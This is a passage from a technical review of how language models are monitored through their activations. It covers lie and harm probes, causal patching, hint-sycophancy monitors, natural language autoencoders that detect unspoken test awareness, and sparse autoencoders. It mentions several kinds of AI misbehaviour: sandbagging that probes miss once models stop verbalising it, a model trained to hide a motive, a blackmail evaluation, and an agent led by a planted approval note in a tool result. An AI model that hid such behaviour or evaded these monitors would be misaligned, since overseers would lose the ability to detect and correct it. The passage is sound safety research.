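A probe that fails on new data may have learned the wrong feature even though the activations contain the information it needed. Wang and colleagues argue that this explains the failures of probes for harmful requests. When they asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly in 96.5% to 100% of cases.

That shows the models can work out whether a request is harmful. It doesn't quite show that the answer was in the recorded activations, because asking about harm may make the model compute something it otherwise wouldn't, or wouldn't at that token. One detector in *Did you lie?* uses this possibility by asking the model whether its last message was a lie and reading the activations at the yes-or-no answer, whatever that answer is.

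When a probe fails on new data, training a new probe on the same recorded activations can show whether the signal is missing or the original probe is bad. Bakker and Louizos did this after their maths probes failed on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The transferred probes scored between 0.524 and 0.531, while probes trained on GPT-OSS itself scored about 0.785. The activations therefore contained information that the transferred probes did not decode correctly.

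However, a successful retraining can mislead. Suppose unit 1 is active when a model lies, and unit 2 tracks answer length. The lies are long in dataset A and short in dataset B.

| Dataset | Units 1 and 2 on lies | Units 1 and 2 on honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |

Subtracting the average for honest answers from the average for lies in dataset A gives a probe with weights (1, 2). On dataset B, this probe scores the lies 1 and the honest answers 4, so it wrongly ranks the honest answer above the lie in every pair. A probe trained on both datasets has weights (1, 0), because the differences in length cancel out, and it makes no mistakes on either. In this example the first probe was bad, and better training data fixes the problem.

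Suppose the observer records only unit 2, which carries information about answer length but not about lying. The probe trained on dataset A still fails on B, and a probe retrained on B is again perfect, because short answers in B are always lies. From these results alone, the observer would wrongly conclude that the recording contains a signal for lying. Training on both datasets together reveals the mistake, because no probe on unit 2 alone can then do better than chance.

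A better test is therefore to train one probe on several kinds of data and try it on a kind it was not trained on. The perfect scores on the diagonal of the Gemma table are weak evidence that a probe generalises in this way, because each comes from a single dataset. The test with unseen styles is closer to this standard, but all its deceptive examples share an instruction to lie. The high-stakes probe comes closest because it has varied training data and outside test sets, although GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the test sets.

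Testing more than one threshold also helps. *The Geometry of Lies* uses one that flags 1% of ordinary Alpaca responses and others that flag 1%, 5% or 10% of a dataset's own honest answers. If a probe misses the lies at the first threshold but catches them at the others, it still ranks the lies above most honest answers, and only its scores have shifted.

If even a probe trained on varied data fails, an observer can record activations at other layers or tokens, or try a more flexible classifier. But these tests all need labelled examples of the new behaviour, and an operator has none for a kind of deception that nobody has yet caught.

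## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can pass every test of transfer and still read something that makes no difference to the model's output. Belinkov describes a case of this, a 2021 experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy. They built training sets in which every sentence had the same value of some linguistic property; for example, every subject might be plural. A model trained on such a set gains nothing by tracking the property, but probes could still predict it from the model's activations.

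### Did the probe learn the task itself?

Before asking what the model does with some information, an experimenter has to check that the accuracy doesn't come from the probe. Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, are the standard check. They replace the real labels with random ones that a probe can learn only by memorising, for example by assigning "dog" to class 3 wherever it occurs. The probe's selectivity is then:

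selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe that scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones has a selectivity of 5 points. One that scores 94% and 60% has a selectivity of 34 points, which makes it better evidence about the activations despite its lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes tended to have high selectivity and more complex ones low selectivity. According to Belinkov, control tasks suit properties of single words, but it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. This makes them harder to use when probing for deception, which is rarely a property of one word.

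Another check is to probe a copy of the model with random weights. Several studies found that probes can extract a good deal of information from such a copy, so a probe on the trained model has to beat the score on the copy, not just chance. Neither check tests whether the model uses the information.

### Removing the information

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether a model uses the information a probe reads by ablating that information. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property need not match how much the model relies on that property for its task.

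The result of such a test is easy to misread. If the output stays the same, the model may not use the property, or the removal may have left enough of it behind. If the output changes, the model may use the property, or the removal may have damaged something else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turn these two worries into measurements. Completeness is how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different quantity.)

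Canby and colleagues worked with BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy" and not with "keys". To measure an intervention, they pass the altered activations to separate probes, trained on other data. Suppose an intervention is meant to erase whether the subject is singular, and one of these probes still gives "singular" a probability of 80%. Perfect erasure would give 50%, and completeness is scaled to run from 0 to 1, so the intervention scores 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. If the aim was to change singular to plural, and the probe gives "plural" 80%, completeness is 0.8. A single score combines the two measures:

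reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity ÷ (completeness + selectivity)

Doing nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. With a completeness of 0.8 and a selectivity of 0.5, reliability is about 0.62.

Every method tested gave up some of one quality to gain more of the other, and none was reliable in all layers. In every layer, switching a property to its opposite was more complete and more reliable than erasing it. The more reliable methods also changed BERT's answers more. An experimenter who erases a property and sees no effect should therefore be slow to conclude that the model ignores it. However, these measurements come from probes, so they would miss any trace of the property that those probes cannot read.

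### Counting squares

Patching avoids some of these problems because it swaps in activations from a real run. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used it on a vision transformer. The model treats patches of an image as tokens and has an extra summary token that gathers information from the whole image. Huang and Chang trained it to count from 1 to 10 black squares and rectangles until it made no mistakes. They trained linear probes to read the count from different tokens, and patched the same kinds of token between images with different counts.

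| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | middle | weakly | yes |
| Object | final | yes, over 90% accuracy | no |
| Summary | middle | yes, about 90% accuracy | no |

Patching the summary token changed the answer only in the final layers.

The strangest result is for object tokens in the middle layers. Huang and Chang used one image with a square and a rectangle, and another with only the square. When they copied the square's activations from the first image into the run on the second, the model's answer rose from 1 to 2, even though the square was already there. The square's token evidently held some information about the rest of the first image. That information was incomplete, because copying a rectangle's activations from an image with three objects into a run with one raised the answer to 2 but never to 3.

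Huang and Chang suggest that attention collects the count from object tokens in the middle layers and stops by the end. It must have stopped by the output of the last layer, because a standard vision transformer computes its answer from the summary token and no information moves between tokens after that point. In the middle layers, the summary token already contains a good estimate of the count, but later layers may still overwrite it.

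These results come from one model on artificial images, with 20 patched pairs. The evidence that a probe can read information the model doesn't use is stronger than the evidence that the model can use information a probe fails to read. Each token has 768 activations and the training set had only about 750 images, so the probes' poor accuracy in the middle layers may be partly due to having too few examples.

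### Taking a truth probe apart

A similar gap can appear within a single probe of a language model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied Google's Gemma-2-9B as it judged factual statements true or false while instructed to answer wrongly. Their probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They broke the probe down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active entries, called latents, from a learned list of 16,384. Each latent has its own direction.

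They ranked the latents by how closely each one's direction lines up with the probe's, and separately by how sharply the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to a small change in the latent. The top 100 of each ranking had 12 latents in common, where chance would give less than one. They then removed latents that ranked high on both lists ("shared"), the same number that ranked high only on the probe list, and the same number chosen at random.

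| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Answers flipped, held-out statements |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 13% to 27% | 12.2% |
| Probe-only | 6% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% |

The range for the shared group covers sets of 16 to 54 latents. The last column is the fairer test, because Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on one half of the statements and removed them on the other. The gap between shared and probe-only latents is much narrower in that column.

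The paper's title also goes further than its results. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model does use at least part of what this probe reads. The attempt to find the influential part from the probe's weights alone failed. A latent can line up perfectly with the probe but rarely be active. When the researchers picked 16 latents by how much they contributed to the probe's score, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction.

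In a run on 800 statements, 90 answers flipped, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips did not make the model honest. The model had initially answered "True" to 710 of the statements, which left few answers that could flip the other way. This is a small preprint on one model, one layer and one task, so the exact percentages matter less than the order of the three groups, which was the same in all five repetitions.

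### Patches that open a dormant pathway

A causal test can also give a positive result for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues explain how with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 2 × h2 + h3

The output ignores h1, and h2 is 0 on every input, so only h3 affects the output on these inputs. Suppose an experimenter suspects that the model uses the direction h1 + h2. Its reading is 1 when the input is 1 and 5 when the input is 5, so it tracks the output perfectly. To test whether the direction matters, the experimenter patches the reading from the run on input 5 into the run on input 1. The sum has to rise by 4, and patching along this direction spreads the change evenly over h1 and h2, so each rises by 2.

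| Run | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along h1 + h2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output is now 5 because the patch pushed h2 to a value that no input ever gives it. The correlation with the input came from h1. The patch therefore makes it look as if h1 + h2 carried the signal, although it did not.

Makelov and colleagues used a patch of this kind to find the dormant direction in GPT-2 small, on the name task described earlier. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find directions that, when patched, would make the model favour the wrong name. The score below is the share of the right name's lead that a patch removes, so a score above 100% means the wrong name comes out ahead on average.

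| Where they searched | Direction found | Same direction, minus the part that later steps ignore | Everything at that location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, removing a component that cannot influence anything downstream eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole layer slightly helps the right name. Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction of this type after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the search creates the pathway more than it discovers one. They recommend searching in the residual stream because every signal at that token position must pass through it.

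#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the feed-forward patch changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they would count as a failed search. The score can mislead here because a patch that lowered the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of its lead without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They answer that models often spread a signal over several components, so three effects of that size would be enough to change the prediction.

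Wu and colleagues' more damaging point is that the test can reject a genuine direction. In the small network, h3 is the one unit that plainly carries the signal. If an experimenter splits the h3 direction into the part the output responds to and the part it ignores, and patches only the first part, the output goes from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. That is 20% of the full effect, so h3 fails the test. The suspect direction h1 + h2 keeps 40% by the same calculation.

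However, the calculation depends on whether the remaining part of the direction is rescaled. Wu and colleagues leave it at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line it spans, which is equivalent to stretching it back to length 1, and then both h3 and h1 + h2 keep their full effect. Neither version of the test distinguishes h3 from h1 + h2 in this network, which has only one output and is therefore a poor test case.

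Wu and colleagues are probably right that activity in ignored directions is normal and no sign of a mistake. But h1 + h2 still doesn't influence the output in an ordinary run, whatever we call the result. A successful patch is better evidence of ordinary use when patching the whole component has a similar effect, as in the residual stream, and when the patched activations stay within the range real inputs produce.

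### Causes and symptoms in a monitor

A monitor on h1 would be useless for controlling that network, but it would predict the output without error. That could be enough for an operator who wants only an alarm, even though h1 does not cause the output.

The risk of monitoring a symptom is that it may stop matching the behaviour. Suppose the network has a second input, z, that feeds h3 but not h1, so that h3 = x + z, and that z was 0 in every test. When x = 1 and z = 4, the output is 5, and a monitor on h3 reads 5 while a monitor on h1 reads only 1. Anything that affects the output through h3 must change h3, including influences that nobody thought to test. But a monitor on h3 can miss the behaviour if it has another route, such as a backup component that bypasses h3.

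If this reasoning applies to real models, recordings of causes should predict behaviour more reliably on new kinds of input than recordings of symptoms. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five tasks by predicting whether a model's answer was correct. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price falls between two limits. Earlier research had identified the intermediate results the model computes for this, such as whether the price is above the lower limit, and where in the network it holds them. Huang, Tao and colleagues labelled answers only on familiar prompts, then changed details that should not matter, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign.

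They tried two ways of using the known mechanism. In value probing, a probe reads an intermediate result, and a reading close to the boundary between two values counts as a warning that the answer may be wrong. Counterfactual simulation takes more work:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and note its answer.
2. Copy the activations that hold the intermediate results into runs on several familiar prompts that the model is known to handle correctly.
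3. Average the probability that those runs now give the answer from step 1.

A high average means the answer depends on the usual mechanism rather than some peculiarity of the new prompt. This method raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier ones, which relied on the model's confidence or on probes placed without knowledge of the mechanism. On familiar prompts, the causal methods only matched or slightly outperformed the confidence scores, so their advantage appeared mainly where the inputs changed.

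Huang and colleagues' result fits the argument for recording causes, but part of the gain may come from the extra patched runs, which a monitor that only reads activations doesn't have. Value probing is a closer comparison to such a monitor, and it also did better than probes placed without causal knowledge when the inputs changed. Both methods require someone to have already mapped how the model does the task, which is feasible for a price comparison. A monitor for lying would need a similar map of how the model produces a lie.

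### Repairing an error that a probe can read

If a probe reads something the model uses, an operator might be able to correct an error by changing what the probe reads. Two 2026 studies tried this and got opposite results.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 500 trivia questions each. The models had between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. They trained probes to tell wrong answers from right ones, then shifted the activations along the probe's direction just before the answer began. They tried shifts of six different strengths on each model, and none of the 42 combinations turned a wrong answer into a right one.

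This doesn't show that the direction was only a symptom. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have been at fault, since they intervened at only one layer and one token position. The probes were also weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. It is surprising that the intervention corrected no answers at all, because even a random disturbance might correct an occasional answer. More fundamentally, a direction that separates wrong answers from right ones contains at most the information that an answer is wrong, so moving along it cannot supply the name of a river that the model never learned.

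*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) used linear probes to read the answer itself from a model's activations. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words at random, added some meaningless text and then asked for the word paired with one of the nouns. The prompt always contained the correct pairing, so a wrong answer could not be due to missing knowledge. When a model answered wrongly, the probes still recovered the right word 32% of the time on average across 14 models, against 12.5% for a guess among the eight words.

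For the repair, the researchers used six pairs and a longer distraction. When the probe and the model disagreed, they shifted the residual stream away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tried, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. These are five of them:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired | Repaired if steered to the true answer |
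|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 93% | 67% | 94% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 89% | 63% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 64% | 31% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 86% | 10% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 94% | 52% | 100% |

The last column distinguishes two causes of poor repair. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering towards the true answer fixes nearly every error, so the layer controls the output and the probe causes the poor repair. In DeepSeek-Coder, even steering towards the true answer rarely helps, so most of the decision must depend on something else. Random shifts of the same size fix 2% to 18% of errors.

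The repair also spoiled between 3% and 36% of the answers that were already correct across the eight models, because the probe is sometimes wrong when the model is right. The repair's success also depends on tuning. In a separate replication that used a fixed layer, it corrected at most 19% of errors in four small models outside the Pythia family. When a later instruction in the prompt changed a pairing, the probe did little better than guessing on the errors of the one model reported, so it provided almost no usable target for steering.

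Together, the two studies suggest that an error a probe can detect can be corrected when the activations contain the right answer and the recorded layer affects the output. Ravulapalli and colleagues did not rerun the trivia task, so this explanation for the difference in results remains a guess.

An operator who doesn't want to alter the model can still use disagreement between the probe and the model to flag likely errors. Ravulapalli and colleagues scored each answer by the probe's confidence, making the score positive if the probe agreed with the model and negative if it did not. Averaged over 16 models, this score detected errors with an AUROC 0.079 higher than the model's own confidence did. The probe's confidence without the comparison added only 0.003, because a probe can assign high confidence to the right word while the model gives the wrong one. A measure of how evenly the model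 spreads its probability over the possible answers requires no probe, and the signed score beat it by only 0.025, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

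## Whether activations say more than the text does

A probe that flags errors may be worth using simply because it takes little compute, but it reveals more than the text does only if it outperforms a text-only baseline, such as a second language model given the transcript.

In principle, activations add no information for someone who has the model's weights and the full text, because running the same weights on the same tokens gives the same activations, apart from small numerical differences.

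An answer can still be easier to extract from activations than from the text. A prompt that asks whether 8,633 is prime determines the answer (no, because it is 89 × 97), but a reader has to work it out. If the model has done so, a probe may find the result along a single direction in activation space.

An observer without the model's weights has more to gain from its activations. Whether the model will answer a trivia question correctly depends on what it memorised in training, which the observer can't tell from the question. The observer could also learn this without the activations, but only by seeing many of the model's earlier answers.

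### Clues in the words

A probe can score well by picking up clues in the transcript, much as the false-facts probe may have detected the instruction to lie. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 conference paper, measures how much probes depend on such clues in detecting sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Filtering out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. Researchers routinely apply this filter when they test monitors that read only text, so a probe tested without it is given an easier task than those monitors.

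The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the probes' AUROC fell from 0.74 on unfiltered data to 0.58 for bias, and from 0.89 to 0.51 for sandbagging. The extra training may have changed how the models represent the behaviour, which would make the probes look worse than they are. But an operator would most want a probe to work in these cases, because the text doesn't reveal the behaviour.

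### Predicting whether an answer is right

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (*Masked by Consensus*, 2026) tested whether a model's own activations are the best guide to whether it will answer correctly. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, on three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. For each model, they trained a linear probe to predict whether it would answer correctly from its activations at the end of the question. They trained other probes to predict the first model's correctness from the activations of a different model reading the same question.

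On the full test sets, another model's activations did about as well as the model's own for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three on maths.

However, any two of the models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. A probe that perfectly predicted Llama's success on factual questions would therefore also predict Qwen's correctly about 80% of the time, without any information specific to Qwen.

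Ashuach and colleagues therefore rescored the same probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On maths they still had no advantage.

This subset puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any signal it picks up about the other model's success is misleading here. The 5% may therefore overstate what a model's own activations add. The same problem could arise in maths, though, and no gap appeared there, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Ashuach and colleagues also found that the advantage on factual questions grew from the early-to-middle layers onwards, which is consistent with the model retrieving facts from memory. The difficulty of a maths problem may instead be detectable from the activations of any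 model that processes it.

### Did a hint change the answer?

One can also test what a recording adds by keeping the model the same and altering the run. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*, using posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The model answers A for yes or B for no, and the user's message includes a hint about which answer the user favours.

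The researchers ran every prompt with and without the hint, and kept only the cases where the model gave the hinted answer when shown the hint. A case is positive if the model answered differently without the hint, and negative if it gave the same answer. In both kinds of case, the transcript shows the model agreeing with its user, so a monitor has to determine whether the hint changed the answer.

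The monitor is a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, that the researchers add to the same model and switch on only after the conversation ends. They then ask the model whether its answer would have changed without the hint, and train the extra weights to make its yes-or-no reply accurate. Attention lets the monitor use what the model stored for every earlier token in every layer, so it doesn't depend on choosing the right layer or token. It can also detect information that isn't in the text. When the researchers added a random vector to the activations in one layer, or subtracted it, monitors learned to tell which they had done.

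The main experiment compares monitors trained on the original run with monitors trained on three altered versions of it:

- In the paraphrased run, another model has reworded the post.
- In the serialized run, every word is the same, but the whole conversation appears inside a single user message, with tags to show who wrote what.
- In the system-prompted run, the words and the chat format are the same, but an added system prompt explains that this is a replay.

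Every monitor has to predict what happened in the original run. Oldfield and colleagues also tried two baselines that need no training. One simply puts the same question to the model. The other uses only the margin, the difference in log-probability between the two possible answers in the original run, since a model that barely preferred the hinted answer may well have chosen the other one without the hint. These are the AUROCs:

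| Monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Margin only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Asking the model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The original run came first in every model, but its average lead over the best altered run was at most 0.014. On Gemma-4-12B, the lead was about 0.004, too small to distinguish from zero.

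In a second task, an agent decides whether to accept a code change after reading a tool result that contains a planted note claiming a human reviewer has already approved it. The original-run monitor again scored about 0.01 higher than the best altered-run monitor. The margin was much less dependable than in the first task, scoring 0.56 on Qwen3-14B, where the original-run monitor scored 0.94. On Gemma-4-12B, the margin scored slightly higher than the original-run monitor, 0.82 to 0.80. The researchers could test only these two models, because the larger ones accepted nearly every change or rejected nearly every one.

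#### Where the original run helped more

The original run often had a larger lead in one group of cases than it did on average. For about 17% of Qwen3-14B's test posts, rewording the post changed the label. The model gave the hinted answer to both versions, so its answer without the hint must have changed. The model was presumably nearly undecided on these posts, so small details of the run could change its answer. Every monitor did worse on them, and the margin's AUROC was as much as 0.275 lower than on the rest, but the original-run monitors had the highest average in all four models.

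The original run also helped the monitor predict whether a particular hint would change Qwen3-14B's answer before the model had seen any hint. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on observing the model as it follows a hint.

#### What the altered runs test

In each altered run, the same model reads the conversation again with all its weights, so none of these runs is a text-only baseline. The high scores show that the original computation adds little to a second reading by the same model, but a different model with only the transcript might do much worse. Even the "original" run was a second reading, because Oldfield and colleagues rebuilt it by replaying the stored tokens. They found that monitors trained on replayed runs performed almost identically to monitors trained on live runs.

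They note that the model chooses between two single-token answers, which suits the margin but may not resemble behaviour that develops over a long task. They also note that they switched off written reasoning and did not investigate why the original run helps or whether the benefit changes with model size.

### Turning activations into sentences

A probe answers a question that someone chose in advance. A tool that describes activations in ordinary language might instead draw attention to something nobody had thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

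1. The verbaliser receives one activation vector, from one token and one layer, and writes a short description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector.

Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction, and adjusts the reconstructor to get closer. The measure of success is:

variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

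Here h is the original vector, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that natural language autoencoders use English where a sparse autoencoder uses a learned list of features, which need to be labelled afterwards.

The formula does not require a description to be true, or even readable. Training from plain copies of the model was unstable, and the verbaliser produced nonsense. The researchers therefore began by training both parts on summaries of the preceding text, written by another Claude model. This brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse,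 which suggests that the two parts did not rely much on a private code.

#### Tests recognised in silence

Anthropic used the method to look for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and flagged the transcript if the method's description of any of them referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

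Flagging a transcript when only one of 50 descriptions mentions a test magnifies small errors. If descriptions wrongly mentioned a test once in every 1,000 tokens, this rule would flag about 5% of transcripts.

Someone reading only the prompts might also have recognised many of these tests, because benchmark questions tend to have a recognisable style. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to seem more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, but a text-only reader might have reacted in the same way. A better check kept the prompts the same and changed the activations. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate. This suggests that the descriptions follow the activations, although the vector may also have changed what the model wrote.

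In one evaluation, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the method flagged fewer transcripts than a search of the model's words. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 tokens can easily miss a short passage.

The most convincing case involved early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to guess that some training examples had paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They later found such examples, which someone could confirm independently.

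They also helped in an audit of a model that researchers had trained to hide a motive. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, agents using the method found the root cause in 12% of runs without seeing any training data, while agents limited to conversation or sparse autoencoders almost never did. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so it may have drawn partly on knowledge in its own weights.

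### Invented details

Descriptions often contain false details. The Decoder reports that, for Opus 4.6, statements about a text's general topic were right about 64% of the time, while specific quotations or numbers were right only 24% of the time. One description of a passage about Korean royal history named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens, and they advise reading descriptions for their themes.

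Training for reconstruction may do little to correct such errors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with activations from 40 conversations. The true description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other activations. It won only 56% to 64% of comparisons against fluent rewrites of itself that contained one, two or four false claims. So a description can contain enough information to identify its activation and still be hard to distinguish from a partly false version.

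It is less clear whether longer training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen instead trained the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that a description could fit, which kept this gain and slowed the growth of unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims and improved results on tests such as spotting when a hint had misled the model, but found that extended training could hurt results on some of these tests.

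These error rates are a poor guide to the claims that matter most, which are about what the model suspects or intends. Such claims might be new information, but the transcript can't confirm them. An observer can check claims about the input against the transcript, but anyone who has the transcript doesn't need those claims.

### Readers with only the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score well on the tests they used to track training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) had already made this comparison for two earlier verbalisers, Patchscopes and LIT, using questions about facts such as a country's currency. On Llama 3.1, LIT answered 64% of the questions correctly and Patchscopes 38%, while the same model given the original text and no activations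 also answered 64%. On Ministral, the text-only baseline scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

These questions were a poor test, because anyone who knew the currency could answer them without looking inside the model. Li and colleagues therefore trained a model on biographies of invented people and gave its activations to verbalisers that had no access to the biographies. Both methods scored 0% on all six attributes, including favourite food and country of origin.

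They also tried the reverse, teaching the facts to the verbaliser but not to the model whose activations it was given. Those activations could not have contained the answers, yet LIT answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the highest scores suggest that the verbaliser was using facts from its own training.

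In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested newer tools, including natural language autoencoders, on behaviour that nobody had implanted. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They collected many such experiments and asked a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict from the transcript whether an edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the rate at which it occurred moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15.

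Opus 4.8 did no better when it could also use natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). The result was the same for a second target model, and with predictors from OpenAI and Google. Three of the four researchers had worked on Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, so unfamiliarity with the tool probably does not explain the result.

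The tools changed some predictions, but the improvements were offset by cases where they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. Natural language autoencoder output explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. A description of what is present at a token doesn't show what would happen if the prompt were different.

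All three tools had helped in earlier audits of models with implanted behaviour, so the results from Karvonen and colleagues don't show that the tools are useless. An auditor looking for a hidden motive may need only one good clue, which further tests can confirm, but predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing what caused the behaviour.

### Which comparison would show a gain

These studies compare activations with different things, and a lead has a different meaning in each case.

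| Comparison | What a lead for the original activations would show |
|---|---|
| Another model that reads only the transcript | The recording helps beyond what this reader can get from the text |
| A probe on another model that reads the same text | The signal is specific to the monitored model |
| A monitor on an altered run of the same model | Details of the original run matter |

Testing whether activations add information to the text requires the first comparison, with the same labelled examples for both sides. Oldfield and colleagues trained their monitors on thousands of examples but had no trained reader of the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues used a transcript reader, but trained neither it nor the version with tools on the prediction task. Both studies got their labels by running the model again under changed conditions, which is better than using someone's interpretation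 of the transcript.

The test cases should also include some that are difficult for the text reader. Li and colleagues suggest using inputs that the target model and the verbaliser answer differently. If the verbaliser switches to the target's answer after receiving the target's activations, it is probably reading them.

Another possible test is to train two versions of a model to produce the same transcript up to some point and then behave differently. A text-only reader can't score above 0.5 on such pairs, because the text is identical, so any better score must come from the activations. A monitor that reads activations would also have to succeed on versions absent from its training data. Otherwise, it might only be recognising which version it was reading.

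## Monitoring with sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes every activation vector with the same learned list of latents, so an operator doesn't have to read or search a new description for each vector, as with a natural language autoencoder. If one latent seems to respond to planted instructions, for example, the operator can raise an alarm whenever it is active. This monitor needs no labelled examples, but it only works if the latent is active whenever the concept is present.

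### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a layer's activations into latents, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activations from them:

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Here a is the original vector, f is the list of latents and â is the reconstruction. The W matrices are learned weights, and the b terms are learned biases. Each row of the encoder scores one latent, much as a linear probe would. The function σ then sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder has one direction per latent and sums these directions, weighted by f.

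One way to make f sparse is to penalise the size of the latents during training:

loss = |a − â|² + λ × (sum of the latents)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The other common way to enforce sparsity is to drop the penalty and keep only the k latents that activate most strongly on each input.

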